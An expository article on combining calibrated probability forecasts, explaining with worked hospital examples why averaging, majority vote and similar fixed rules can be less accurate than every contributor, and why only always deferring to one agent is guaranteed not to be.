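# Reliability guarantees for combined forecasts: when a group can be kept from doing worse than its least accurate member

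## Calibrated forecasters and the rules that combine them

Forecast combination turns the probabilities that several people or computer models give for the same event into one answer. A reliability guarantee means that, whatever the cases turn out to be, the combined answers will be right at least as often as those of the least accurate contributor. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that, for yes-or-no questions, a fixed rule that depends only on the probabilities can provide this guarantee in essentially one way, by always following the same contributor. The only exception concerns forecasts of complete certainty.

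Suppose a patient may have pneumonia. A radiologist who has seen the chest scan puts the probability at 70%. The family doctor, who knows the patient's history, puts it at 35%. The hospital gives antibiotics when pneumonia is more likely than not, so it would treat the patient if it used the radiologist's estimate but not if it used the family doctor's. Which estimate should it use?

Disagreements this wide are easy to find. In *Variability in Provider Assessment of Sepsis and Potential of Host Response Technology*, Kraus, O'Neal and colleagues (2023) gave 26 specialists the same short description of a patient with possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Half put the probability of sepsis above 50%, 38% put it below, and 12% put it at exactly 50%. The researchers deliberately wrote a hard case and built the study around one company's sepsis test, so it probably exaggerates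 how much specialists would disagree about a routine patient.

An agent is a person, a model or any other source that gives a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. The two answers are called classes. An agent names yes when its probability is above one half and no when it is below, so in the hospital example the radiologist names yes and the family doctor names no. Peng and colleagues adopt the convention that a probability of exactly one half counts as yes.

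### Calibration

An agent is calibrated if, for every probability p it uses, the outcome is yes in a fraction p of the cases to which it assigns p. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the usual example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 60% of the days given a 60% chance of rain. With Y equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, and P for the agent's forecast, the condition is Pr(Y = 1 | P = p) = p.

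Two calibrated agents can disagree about the same patient without either making a mistake. Suppose 90 of 200 patients have pneumonia. A radiologist sorts them by scan. Of the 100 with a suspicious scan, 70 are ill, and of the 100 with a clear scan, 20 are, so she reports 70% for the first group and 20% for the second. A family doctor sorts the same 200 by history. Of the 100 with a worrying history, 55 are ill, and of the 100 with a reassuring one, 35 are, so he reports 55% for the first group and 35% for the second. Both doctors are calibrated, yet a patient with a suspicious scan and a reassuring history gets 70% from her and 35% from him. Gopalan and Hu similarly observe that one calibrated forecaster may put the chance of rain at 60% and another at only 30% on the same day, because the two are averaging over different sets of days. Peng and colleagues construct the calibrated agents in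 their proof by dividing the cases into groups in this way and having the agent report, for each case, the share of yes answers in its group.

Being calibrated takes no particular skill. A locum who has never met these patients and reports 45% for each of them is calibrated too, since 90 out of 200 is 45%. This forecaster, who always reports the base rate (the overall share of yes answers), is the standard example of a calibrated agent whose forecasts don't distinguish one case from another. Gopalan and Hu use it, as does Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that an algorithm can achieve calibration under very mild assumptions, but according to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), such algorithms often just converge to more or less stable base rates.

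A decision maker can take a calibrated forecast at face value. Gopalan and Hu suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain would carry the umbrella whenever that chance was at least 10%. Someone with only a calibrated forecast should do the same whenever the forecast is at least 10%. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) makes the general point that calibration is strictly weaker than having the best possible probability for each case, but a decision maker can still act as though the forecast were that probability. Simeone proves that acting on the calibrated forecast as it stands is the best policy on average among all those that depend on the case only through that forecast.

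The condition "only through the forecast" no longer holds for a hospital that has two forecasts. Gopalan and Hu warn that a forecaster can be calibrated over a whole population but badly miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history. The patients to whom the family doctor gives 35% are such a subgroup, and the radiologist's calibration over all patients doesn't determine how many of her 70% cases within it are ill.

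Real doctors don't reach even the ordinary kind of calibration. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, described the same 65-year-old man to 553 primary-care practitioners. He had foul-smelling urine but no pain, and then a positive urine culture. The middle half of their estimates that he had a urinary tract infection ran from 30% to 95%, while the scientific evidence supported 8.3% at most. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 physicians gave a median of 10% for a case of possible breast cancer where the evidence supported 0.2%. According to Simeone, statistical adjustment on past data can partly correct such errors. The theorem therefore assumes better calibration than real doctors have. This makes it a stronger result, because the failures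 it describes can't be blamed on badly judged individual probabilities.

### Accuracy as average confidence

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the class named is right. For a calibrated agent, anyone can work it out from the forecasts alone, without seeing a single outcome. When the agent reports a p above one half it names yes, and a share p of those cases are yes. When it reports a p below one half it names no, and a share 1 − p of those cases are no. Either way the agent is right in a share max(p, 1 − p) of the cases, a quantity one can call its confidence. Averaging over all the cases gives

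accuracy = E[max(P, 1 − P)].

The radiologist reports 70% half the time and 20% half the time, so her accuracy is the mean of 0.70 and 0.80, or 75%. Out of 200 patients, she is right about 70 of the 100 with suspicious scans and 80 of the 100 with clear ones. The family doctor's accuracy is the mean of 0.55 and 0.65, or 60%. The locum always answers no and is right 55% of the time.

No calibrated agent facing these patients can be less accurate than the locum. A calibrated agent's forecasts average out to the base rate, here 45%. Because confidence, max(p, 1 − p), is a convex function of the forecast p, spreading the forecasts around 45% can raise the average confidence but never lower it. For a calibrated agent, average confidence equals accuracy. Simeone proves the more general result that, for any payoff, a decision maker using a calibrated forecast gets on average the performance the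 forecast leads them to expect.

The published paper mistakenly gives a classifier's accuracy as E|Ŷ − Y|, the expected absolute difference between the predicted class and the true one. This is the error rate, since the difference is 0 when the prediction is right and 1 when it is wrong, and accuracy is one minus that rate. The mistake does not affect the theorem, because Peng and colleagues use the correct formula above for an individual agent's accuracy and use "accuracy" in its ordinary sense in their proof.

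### Combining rules

A combining rule is a fixed function from the agents' probabilities on a case to a class, yes or no. Someone chooses it before seeing any cases, and the same probabilities always produce the same class. The scan, the history and the doctors' track records are not among its inputs. Peng and colleagues discuss three rules that most people would think of first. For n agents with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ they are:

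- Averaging. Answer yes if (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n is above one half, and no if it is below.
- Majority vote. Let each agent name a class, and answer with the class that more of them name.
- Following the most confident agent. Find the agent whose probability is furthest from one half, meaning the largest |pᵢ − ½|, and answer with the class that agent names.

Each rule also needs a fixed convention for ties. The three rules often give the same answer. On the sepsis panel, for example, averaging and majority vote both give yes, because the mean estimate was 53.7% and more specialists were above one half than below it. The rules can also disagree. With forecasts of 90%, 40% and 40%, the average is about 57%, so averaging and following the most confident agent both give yes, but majority vote gives no. With forecasts of 10%, 60% and 85%, averaging and majority vote both give yes, but following the most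 confident agent gives no, because 10% is 40 points from one half and 85% is only 35.

A calibrated agent's accuracy can be calculated from its forecasts, but a combining rule's accuracy cannot, and this causes most of the difficulty. Suppose the radiologist and the family doctor from the earlier example work in two hospitals, one in the city and one in the county, with 200 patients each.

| Radiologist | Family doctor | Patients in each hospital | Ill, city | Ill, county |
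|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 55% | 50 | 50 | 35 |
| 70% | 35% | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| 20% | 55% | 50 | 5 | 20 |
| 20% | 35% | 50 | 15 | 0 |

Both doctors are calibrated in both hospitals. In each hospital, the radiologist forecasts 70% for 100 patients, of whom 70 are ill (50 + 20 in the city, 35 + 35 in the county), and the other three forecasts are calibrated in the same way. Each pair of forecasts is also equally common in the two hospitals. But among patients given 70% by the radiologist and 35% by the family doctor, 20 out of 50 are ill in the city and 35 out of 50 in the county. Being right more often than not about these patients therefore means withholding treatment in the city and treating in the county, and the two forecasts alone can't show which hospital a patient is in. The joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, which gives how often each pair of forecasts occurs with each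 outcome, would determine the right choice.

### Worst member, average member, best member

A cautious rule answers yes only when both doctors say yes. It is correct for 160 of the 200 patients in the city (80%) and 130 of the 200 in the county (65%).

A combination achieves complementarity when it is more accurate than its most accurate member, here the radiologist at 75%. The cautious rule does this in the city. People usually aim for complementarity when they pair a human with a machine. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) uses the word in the same sense, for joint decisions that improve on either party individually, although its theorems compare the combination with the human alone. The paper also identifies the difficulty that the two hospitals illustrate. A decision maker who knows the joint distribution can benefit from any new signal in the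 machine's forecast, but one who doesn't know it may be unable to guarantee any gain.

A weaker benchmark is the average member's accuracy, 67.5%, which the hospital could expect if it tossed a coin for each patient to decide which doctor to follow. In the county, the cautious rule is less accurate than this, but still more accurate than the worst member, the family doctor, at 60%.

A combining rule is reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent in every setting with calibrated agents, whatever the joint distribution. Meeting this standard in two hospitals therefore doesn't show that a rule is reliable. Peng and colleagues proved that every reliable rule amounts to fixed deference, meaning that it always follows the same agent, as long as all the forecasts lie strictly between 0 and 1. When another agent reports exactly 0 or 1, the rule can safely follow that agent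 instead, because a calibrated agent who is certain is never wrong.

Fixed deference meets the worst-member standard. A hospital that always follows the radiologist is exactly as accurate as she is, so it cannot be less accurate than its least accurate doctor. But it can never be more accurate than she is either, so fixed deference rules out complementarity. Averaging, majority vote and following the most confident agent all allow complementarity, but all three are unreliable. The cautious rule is unreliable too. Although it was more accurate than both doctors in the city, there must be another hospital, staffed by calibrated doctors, where it is less accurate than every one of them.

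## How averaging, majority vote and following the most confident agent fall below every member

In a hospital with only 32 patients, averaging and following the most confident agent can both be less accurate than either of the hospital's two doctors. The doctors, agent 1 and agent 2, each give every patient a probability of pneumonia. Patients with the same pair of forecasts all have the same outcome, so six rows describe all 32 patients.

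| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Pneumonia | Patients | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | no | 3 | 52.5% |
| 80% | 100% | yes | 12 | 90% |
| 100% | 25% | yes | 1 | 62.5% |
| 25% | 80% | no | 3 | 52.5% |
| 100% | 80% | yes | 12 | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | yes | 1 | 62.5% |

The last three rows repeat the first three with the two agents swapped. Agent 1 gives 80% to 15 patients, of whom 12 are ill. It gives 25% to 4 patients, of whom 1 is ill, and 100% to 13 patients, all of whom are ill. Agent 1 is therefore calibrated, and so is agent 2, because of the swap.

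Each doctor makes four mistakes. Three patients given an 80% chance of pneumonia don't have it, and one patient given a 25% chance does. That leaves 28 right answers out of 32, or 87.5%.

Averaging gives yes for all 32 patients, because every average in the table is above one half. Following the most confident agent also gives yes for all of them. When one doctor reports 80% and the other 25%, the rule follows the first, because 80% is 30 points from one half and 25% is only 25 points from it. In the other rows it follows a doctor who is certain. Both rules are wrong about the six patients without pneumonia and right about the other 26, or 81.25%.

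The two rules use everything the doctors report, but they are only as accurate as a locum who has examined nobody and knows only the base rate. Since 26 of the 32 patients are ill, the locum would report 81.25% for every patient, answer yes every time and be right about the same 26.

The two doctors' forecasts together contain enough information to get all 32 patients right. Anyone who had seen the table would know, for example, that 80% from one doctor and 25% from the other means no pneumonia in this hospital. Even the cautious rule, which answers yes only when both doctors say yes, gets 30 right, missing only the two ill patients for whom one doctor forecasts 100% and the other 25%.

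Among the 16 patients in the first three rows, agent 1 is correct for 13, agent 2 for 15, and each rule for 13, so the rules only tie with the less accurate agent. The swapped rows add 16 more patients and reverse the two agents' results. Across all 32 patients, each agent is correct for 28 and each rule for only 26. Peng and colleagues use this construction, with arbitrary forecasts and any number of agents, to prove their general theorem.

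### Where the confident agent goes wrong

Agent 1's 80% is calibrated, since 80% of the 15 patients who get it have pneumonia. Agent 2 is certain about the 12 who are ill and gives 25% to the three who are not. So none of the patients to whom agent 1 gives 80% and agent 2 gives 25% have pneumonia.

Only these patients matter for the rule, because when two agents name the same class, it makes no difference which one the rule follows. Whether following the more confident agent helps therefore depends on how often that agent is right when the two disagree. Calibration determines how often an agent is right overall, but not how its errors divide between agreements and disagreements. Peng and colleagues explain the failure by noting that a forecast of 95% may be far from calibrated once one accounts for the other agents' forecasts and the fact that the rule selected it.

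The example can use their figure of 95% if the doctors report 95% and 10% instead of 80% and 25%, and the numbers of patients in the first three rows change from 3, 12 and 1 to 9, 171 and 1. The last three rows change in the same way, for a total of 362 patients. Of the 180 patients to whom a doctor gives 95%, 171 are ill, and of the 10 to whom a doctor gives 10%, 1 is ill, so both doctors are still calibrated. Each doctor is now wrong about 10 patients, while each rule is wrong about 18. The doctors are much more confident and much more accurate than before, yet combining their forecasts nearly doubles the number of errors, compared with an increase of half in the smaller hospital.

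Averaging can fail even when the average is much further above one half than 52.5%, because an average of calibrated forecasts need not be calibrated. With forecasts of 95% and 40%, and with 3, 57 and 2 patients in the rows, the average for the misjudged patients is 67.5%, yet none of them is ill. Each doctor is wrong about 5 of the 124 patients, and both rules are wrong about 6.

The example doesn't depend on forecasts of 100% either, which matters because certainty is the theorem's only exception. Take the original hospital with a hundred times as many patients, and suppose that in every row where a doctor was certain, one patient in a hundred turns out not to have pneumonia. To stay calibrated, the doctors must now report 99%, 79.2% and 24.75% instead of 100%, 80% and 25%, so nobody is certain about any patient. Each doctor is correct for 86.75% of the 3,200 patients, and both rules are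 correct for 80.4%.

### Three agents and a misleading majority

With only two agents, majority vote repeats their answer if they agree and leaves the decision to a tie-breaking rule if they disagree. Counting ties as yes would produce the same 26 right answers in the 32-patient hospital. A proper test of majority vote therefore needs at least three agents.

Suppose three agents are always 60% confident, so each reports either 60% or 40% in every case. Out of ten cases, all three are right in four. In each of the other six, exactly one agent is right, and each agent is the one that is right in two of them. Every agent is therefore right in 4 + 2 = 6 cases out of ten, which matches its 60% confidence. The majority is right only in the four cases where all three agents are right.

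Each of these ten patterns occurs once when the outcome is yes and once when it is no, making twenty cases. This ensures that the agents are calibrated, not merely right 60% of the time.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Cases with outcome yes | Cases with outcome no | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 4 | 0 | 60% |
| 60% | 40% | 40% | 2 | 0 | 46.7% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% | 2 | 0 | 46.7% |
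| 40% | 40% | 60% | 2 | 0 | 46.7% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 | 4 | 40% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 2 | 53.3% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 0 | 2 | 53.3% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 0 | 2 | 53.3% |

Agent 1 reports 60% in ten cases, of which six are yes (4 + 2) and four are no (2 + 2). It reports 40% in the other ten, of which four are yes, so it is calibrated. The table is symmetric across the three agents, so the other two are calibrated as well. Each agent is right in 12 of the 20 cases, but the majority is right in only 8.

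Averaging gives the same answers as majority vote in every row. All three agents are always equally confident, so the average forecast is above one half exactly when most of them said yes. Equal confidence also means that following the most confident agent requires a tie-breaking rule. If ties go to agent 1, the method is the same as fixed deference and scores 12. If ties go to the majority, it scores 8.

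An accuracy of 40% is worse than tossing a coin. It is also worse than reporting the base rate of 50% for every case, which would make a locum right in half of them. So a combination of calibrated agents can do worse than the base-rate forecaster, even though no single calibrated agent can. A rule that sided with the minority would make no mistakes in these twenty cases, because the lone dissenter is always right, but it would be a strange rule to choose in advance and would do badly in most other settings.

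In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues listed every way in which three classifiers (programs that assign each case to a class) can each be right about exactly six cases out of ten. There are 28 ways, ignoring which classifier is which. The arrangement above is the worst, with the majority right about four cases. In the best, the majority is right about nine, because two classifiers are right about each of those nine and all three are wrong about the tenth.

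In 12 of the 28 arrangements, the majority vote beats 64.8%, the accuracy it would have if the three classifiers' errors were independent. In 11 it matches its members' accuracy of 60%, and in 5 it does worse than its members. With 100 cases instead of ten, there are 36,151 arrangements, and the majority vote does worse than its members in 31% of them. These counts are not probabilities because, as Kuncheva and colleagues point out, nobody knows which arrangements are likely in practice.

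In the worst arrangement, the agents overlap only partly in which cases they get right. Kuncheva and colleagues measured overlap with Yule's Q, a statistic that is 0 for two independent classifiers and 1 for two identical ones, and in this arrangement it is only 0.33 for each pair. The majority does worse when two agents are wrong and outvote a third that is right, which can happen only if the agents differ. Three identical classifiers are always right or wrong together, so their majority keeps the full 60%.

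### The worst that a majority can do

Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues (2003), in *Limits on the Majority Vote Accuracy in Classifier Fusion*, derived the best and worst possible results for groups of any size. Let there be L = 2m + 1 agents, each with accuracy p, so that m + 1 votes make a majority. If p is above one half, the lowest possible accuracy of the majority is

(Lp − m)/(m + 1).

The formula follows from counting correct votes. Call the majority's accuracy A. In the share A of cases where the majority is right, there are at most L correct votes per case. In the remaining share, 1 − A, there are at most m, because one more would turn the majority around. The average number of correct votes per case is Lp, so

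Lp ≤ A·L + (1 − A)·m = m + A(m + 1),

and solving for A gives the limit. A group reaches the limit when the agents are unanimous every time the majority is right and exactly m of them are right every time it is wrong, with these narrow defeats shared out evenly. Three agents with an accuracy of 60% can therefore fall to (1.8 − 1)/2 = 40%, as they did above.

This argument also applies to calibrated agents. For any p above one half, each agent can report either p or 1 − p, with every pattern occurring once with each outcome, as in the twenty cases. The agents are then calibrated, and the majority is still at the limit.

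Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, describe the worst case for majority vote as one of wasted votes. A correct vote has no effect when the majority is wrong, and in the worst case as many correct votes as possible are wasted this way, because the agents who are right are one vote short of a majority each time the group is wrong. When the group is right, every agent is right, so the correct votes beyond a bare majority are wasted too.

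The more accurate the agents are, the less accuracy the group can lose. If three agents are each 70% accurate, the group's accuracy can fall to 55%. If they are each 80% accurate, it can fall to 70%, and if they are each 90% accurate, to 85%.

Adding agents lowers the worst-case accuracy of a majority vote. If each agent has accuracy p = 60%, the worst case is 40% for three agents, 33% for five, 27% for eleven and 21% for 101, and it approaches 2p − 1, or 20%, as the group grows. Condorcet's jury theorem, the source of the usual intuition about crowds, assumes that members judge independently. Without independence, a larger group can have more correct votes on the losing side.

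### At most twice the average error

The majority's error rate is still at most twice the average error rate of its members, no matter how the agents' errors are distributed.

If 100 agents each judge the same 100 cases with an average error rate of 10%, then 1,000 of their 10,000 votes are wrong. The majority can be wrong about a case only if at least 50 agents are wrong about it, and 1,000 wrong votes are enough for at most 20 such cases. The majority's error rate is therefore at most 20%, twice the agents' average.

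The general proof is the same count. Let W be the share of agents who are wrong about a case, so that the average of W over all cases, E[W], is the members' average error rate. Every case in which the majority errs has W of at least one half and so contributes at least one half to that average. Hence

Pr(majority wrong) ≤ Pr(W ≥ ½) ≤ 2·E[W].

The second step applies Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be large, given its average. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) credits the bound to Langford and Shawe-Taylor (2002), and *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) still counts it among the classical tools for analysing majority votes. The agents need not be calibrated, independent or equally accurate.

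The factor of two cannot be lowered if the bound is to hold for groups of every size. As the group grows, the majority's worst-case accuracy tends to 2p − 1, so its error rate tends to 2(1 − p), twice each member's. The factor is lower in small groups, at most 2 − 1/(m + 1) for L = 2m + 1 equally accurate agents. For three agents it is at most 1.5, which is why members who were wrong 40% of the time produced a majority that was wrong 60% of the time.

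Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, use examples of another kind to show that the bound is tight. In one, slightly fewer than half of the classifiers are always right, and all the others are wrong about the same small set of cases. With 101 classifiers, 50 might be perfect and 51 wrong about the same 10% of cases. The average error rate is then about 5%, and the majority vote's is 10%.

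This majority is nearly twice as bad as its average member, but no worse than its worst members, the 51 who outvote the rest. It is therefore not a counterexample to reliability, which requires only that the group be at least as accurate as its least accurate agent. The arrangement found by Kuncheva and colleagues is a counterexample because its members are all equally accurate, so a majority that is less accurate than the average member is also less accurate than the worst.

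The bound is a modest guarantee. If the members are right 95% of the time on average, the majority is right at least 90% of the time, which may be good enough for some purposes. If they average 60%, the guaranteed minimum falls to 20%, and at 50% it falls to zero. Theisen and colleagues call the bound almost always uninformative in practice, and *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* similarly observes that real majorities typically do better than their average member.

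### When a majority vote does no harm

To explain why real majorities behave so much better than the worst case, Theisen and colleagues introduce a condition they call competence. A group is competent if, for every t between 0 and ½,

Pr(t ≤ W < ½) ≥ Pr(½ ≤ W ≤ 1 − t).

The left side is the share of cases in which the majority is right but at least a share t of the agents are wrong. The right side is the share in which the majority is wrong or the vote is tied, and at least a share t of the agents are right. So contested victories must be at least as common as contested defeats, whatever value of t defines a contested case. The three agents in the twenty cases fall far short of this, with no contested victories and contested defeats in 60% of the cases.

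Under this condition the majority's error rate is no higher than the average error rate of its members. An identity from Brown and Kuncheva makes the reason easy to see:

majority error = average error − G + B.

Here G is the average share of agents who are wrong, counting only the cases where the majority is right, and B is the average share who are right, counting only the cases where the majority is wrong. Brown and Kuncheva call these quantities good and bad diversity. In the example with the 60% agents, G is 0 and B is one third of the agents in 60% of the cases, or 0.2, so the majority's error is 0.4 − 0 + 0.2 = 0.6. Competence compares the dissent behind G with the dissent behind B at every level t, and adding up these comparisons gives G ≥ B. The majority then can't do worse than the average member, and therefore can't do worse than the least accurate one.

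*How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) informally paraphrases the condition as saying that, on average across the data, more classifiers are likely to be right than wrong. This understates the condition, because a majority can be right more often than not and still be less accurate than every member. For example, three agents that are each 70% accurate can have a majority that is right in only 55% of cases.

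The exact condition, however, is stricter than necessary. Suppose five agents judge ten cases, with exactly one agent wrong in each of nine cases and three wrong in the tenth. The majority is wrong 10% of the time and the average agent 24% of the time, so voting helps a great deal. Yet the group isn't competent, because it has one defeat by three votes to two and no victory by the same margin. The majority only requires G to be at least as large as B.

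Theisen and colleagues tested the competence condition on groups of 5 to 100 trained classifiers, using cases not used in training. The tasks included recognising images, judging film reviews and predicting whether chemicals are toxic. The condition held in almost every test, including on an existing collection of deliberately corrupted photographs. It failed slightly on two of seven language tasks, for which they had trained 25 copies of the language model BERT. Theisen and colleagues suggest that small samples may have caused these failures.

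This is good evidence about groups of similar programs trained for the same task. It is much weaker evidence about a radiologist, a family doctor and a computer model, who may be wrong for quite different reasons. To check competence for them, a hospital would need a record of how each had judged the same past cases with known outcomes. With that record, it could simply count how often the majority had been right and compare that with each member. Nobody can tell from the forecasts alone, however well calibrated, whether the condition holds. Suppose that in the twenty cases the majority were right whenever the vote was split, and that the outcome were yes in two of the four cases where all three agents report 60% and in two of the four where all three report 40%. The agents would give the same forecasts and would still be calibrated, but the group would be competent and its majority would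 be right in 16 cases instead of 8.

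## Why every fixed rule fails unless it follows one agent

A hospital could try many rules besides averaging, majority vote and following the most confident agent. It could give the radiologist's forecast more weight than the family doctor's, average the odds instead of the probabilities, or look up the answer in a table that covers every pair of forecasts. Peng and colleagues proved a theorem that covers all of these rules, because it assumes only that the same forecasts always produce the same class.

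Write C(p₁, …, pₙ) for the class that a combining rule C gives when the n agents report p₁, …, pₙ. The theorem says that if C is reliable, there is one agent, call it k, for whom two things hold whenever all n forecasts lie strictly between 0 and 1:

- If pₖ is not exactly one half, C(p₁, …, pₙ) is the class that agent k names.
- If pₖ is exactly one half, C(p₁, …, pₙ) is always the same class, whatever the others report.

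Agent k must be the same for every combination of forecasts. Even a weighted average that gives the radiologist a weight of 99% and the family doctor 1% breaks this condition and is therefore unreliable. When the radiologist reports 50.2% and the family doctor reports 10%, the weighted average is 49.8%, so the hospital overrules the radiologist.

### Building a hospital in which the rule fails

The proof takes any rule other than fixed deference and constructs a setting where the rule is less accurate than every agent. The cautious rule, which answers yes only when both doctors say yes, is a good example because it was more accurate than either doctor in the city hospital.

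An agent is calibrated if it sorts the cases into groups, in any way, and reports the share of yes answers in each group. The two doctors earlier did this, one sorting patients by scan and the other by history. An example hospital can therefore use any patients, outcomes and groups, with no need to check afterwards that its doctors are calibrated.

Suppose the rule contradicts agent k at some combination of forecasts p₁, …, pₙ, all strictly between 0 and 1, with pₖ ≠ ½. For example, the cautious rule contradicts the radiologist when she reports 70% and the family doctor reports 35%, because she predicts yes and the rule answers no. Peng and colleagues use such a contradiction to construct a setting with n + 1 kinds of case, numbered 0 to n.

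Cases of kind 0 have the opposite outcome to the rule's answer, and all other cases have the same outcome as the rule's answer. Agent i cannot tell kind 0 from kind i, but it recognises every other kind and is certain about it. If the rule's answer is no, as in the example, then kind 0 is yes and the rest are no. Give kind 0 a weight of 1 and kind i a weight of (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ. The share of yes answers in agent i's mixed group is then

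1 / (1 + (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) = pᵢ,

so agent i reports pᵢ for both kinds. If the rule's answer is yes, swap the outcomes and use the weights pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ).

In cases of kind 0, every agent i reports its pᵢ. With these forecasts, the rule gives the answer that is now wrong, so the weight of its errors is at least 1, whatever it does in the other cases.

Each agent i can be wrong only about kind 0 or kind i. It puts both in the same class, and they have opposite outcomes, so it is wrong about exactly one of them. It predicts the more common outcome in that class, so it is wrong about the lighter kind, whose weight is at most 1. Therefore no agent makes more errors than the rule. Agent k makes strictly fewer because it disagrees with the rule about kind 0 and is right, so it is wrong only about kind k, whose weight is below 1.

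With forecasts of 70% and 35%, the weights are 1, 3/7 and 13/7, which scale up to 7, 3 and 13 patients. The radiologist is wrong about 3 of these 23 patients, while the family doctor and the cautious rule are each wrong about 7.

### Mixing the settings

The cautious rule is now less accurate than the radiologist, but only ties with the family doctor. To make it less accurate than him too, we need forecasts where it contradicts him, such as 20% from her and 55% from him. The same construction gives a second group of 11, 44 and 9 patients. He is wrong about 9 of them, and she and the rule are each wrong about 11. Together, the two groups form a hospital with 87 patients.

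| Radiologist | Family doctor | Pneumonia | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35% | yes | 7 |
| 70% | 0% | no | 3 |
| 0% | 35% | no | 13 |
| 20% | 55% | yes | 11 |
| 20% | 0% | no | 44 |
| 0% | 55% | no | 9 |

The radiologist makes 14 mistakes (3 + 11) and the family doctor makes 16 (7 + 9). The doctors never both say yes, so the cautious rule treats nobody and is wrong about all 18 patients who are ill.

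The general argument is similar. If a rule does not always follow the same agent, then for every agent k there is some combination of forecasts at which the rule contradicts k. There is therefore a setting Sₖ in which the rule is less accurate than k and no more accurate than any other agent. (The case in which the rule departs from an agent only when that agent reports exactly one half needs separate treatment.) In an equal mixture of S₁, …, Sₙ, the accuracy of the rule and of each agent is the average of its accuracies in the separate settings. The rule is less accurate than agent 1 in S₁ and no more accurate in the others, so it is less accurate than agent 1 on average. The same reasoning applies to every other agent.

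Mixing the settings keeps each doctor calibrated. If 70% of the patients to whom a doctor assigns a 70% chance of illness are ill in each setting, then 70% of them are ill in the mixture. Mixing also doesn't change the rule's answers, because they depend only on the forecasts. Equal parts are convenient, but any mixture that includes some of every setting works, so the hospital above can combine groups of 23 and 64.

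The 32-patient hospital, in which averaging and following the most confident agent both did worse than either doctor, is built the same way. When agent 1 forecasts 80% and agent 2 forecasts 25%, both rules answer yes, contradicting agent 2. The weights are 1 for the patients without pneumonia, 0.8/0.2 = 4 for those agent 1 confuses with them, and 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 for those agent 2 confuses with them. Multiplying by three gives the 3, 12 and 1 patients in the first three rows. The other three rows are built for forecasts of 25% from agent 1 and 80% from agent 2, where both rules contradict agent 1.

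A single setting is sometimes enough to show that a rule fails. If a rule ever answers no when every agent answers yes, it is less accurate than every agent in the setting built from those forecasts. A reliable rule must therefore agree with the agents when they are unanimous, at least when none of them reports exactly 0, ½ or 1.

### When the leading agent reports exactly one half

A hospital might always follow the radiologist except when she reports exactly 50%, and then ask the family doctor. The theorem rules this out, even though the exception seems harmless because her own forecast gives no reason to prefer either answer.

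Suppose she gives 50% to four patients. The family doctor gives 60% to the two who are well and 40% to the two who are ill. The rule is then wrong about all four, while she is wrong about only two. He is still calibrated if he also gives 60% to three other patients who are ill and 40% to three who are well. She is certain and right about those six. Among these ten patients, she makes two mistakes, and he and the rule each make four. Now add three more patients, two of them ill. She gives each a two-thirds chance of being ill, and he is certain and right about all three. She and the rule each make one more mistake, and he makes none. Of the 13 patients, she is wrong about three, he is wrong about four and the rule is wrong about five.

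Peng and colleagues prove the general case with a similar pair of settings. In the first, the rule is less accurate than agent k because its answers at one half vary. In the second, the rule matches agent k, and every other agent is more accurate. Mixing the two with enough weight on the second makes the rule less accurate than every agent. This can't happen if the rule always gives the same answer at one half, because half of those cases are yes and half are no.

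### Agents who are certain

Before proving the theorem, Peng and colleagues restate it as an equivalence, in which a rule is reliable if and only if it satisfies the two conditions for some agent k. They prove only that a reliable rule must satisfy the conditions. The converse is false, because the conditions apply only when all the forecasts lie strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose a rule follows the radiologist when neither doctor is certain, but answers no whenever either of them reports 100%. This rule satisfies both conditions. But in a ward where every patient has pneumonia and both doctors are certain of it, the rule is wrong about every patient even though both doctors are right. The equivalence therefore needs a further condition for agents who are certain. When an agent is certain, the rule may give either agent k's usual answer or the certain agent's, but it must not contradict both.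 Only the restatement is mistaken. The theorem as first stated, that every reliable rule is essentially fixed deference, is correct.

For every rule except fixed deference, a small change to the constructed hospital leaves no doctor certain, and the rule still fails. This answers a more serious doubt about the proof, because the theorem restricts what a rule does when nobody is certain, yet each doctor in the original hospitals is certain about many patients. In the 32-patient hospital, for example, averaging and following the most confident agent both still failed after such a change.

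Change each outcome in the construction to its opposite with a small probability ε. An agent who used to report 100% now reports 1 − ε, and one who used to report 0% now reports ε. A group in which a share q of the outcomes were yes now has a share

q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

This also shifts the other forecasts, and an arbitrary rule might give a different answer to the shifted forecasts. To avoid the shift, the construction can start from slightly more extreme numbers, qᵢ = (pᵢ − ε)/(1 − 2ε), because the flipping turns each qᵢ back into exactly pᵢ. If ε is small enough, every qᵢ lies strictly between 0 and 1, and on the same side of one half as pᵢ.

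In cases of kind 0, the agents then report the original p₁, …, pₙ, and the rule gives the answer that is now almost always wrong. The rule may answer the other cases differently, since the forecasts of 0% and 100% have changed, but the proof doesn't depend on those answers. Flipping turns an accuracy of A into ε + (1 − 2ε)A. This shrinks every gap in accuracy by the same factor and leaves the order unchanged, so the rule is still less accurate than every agent.

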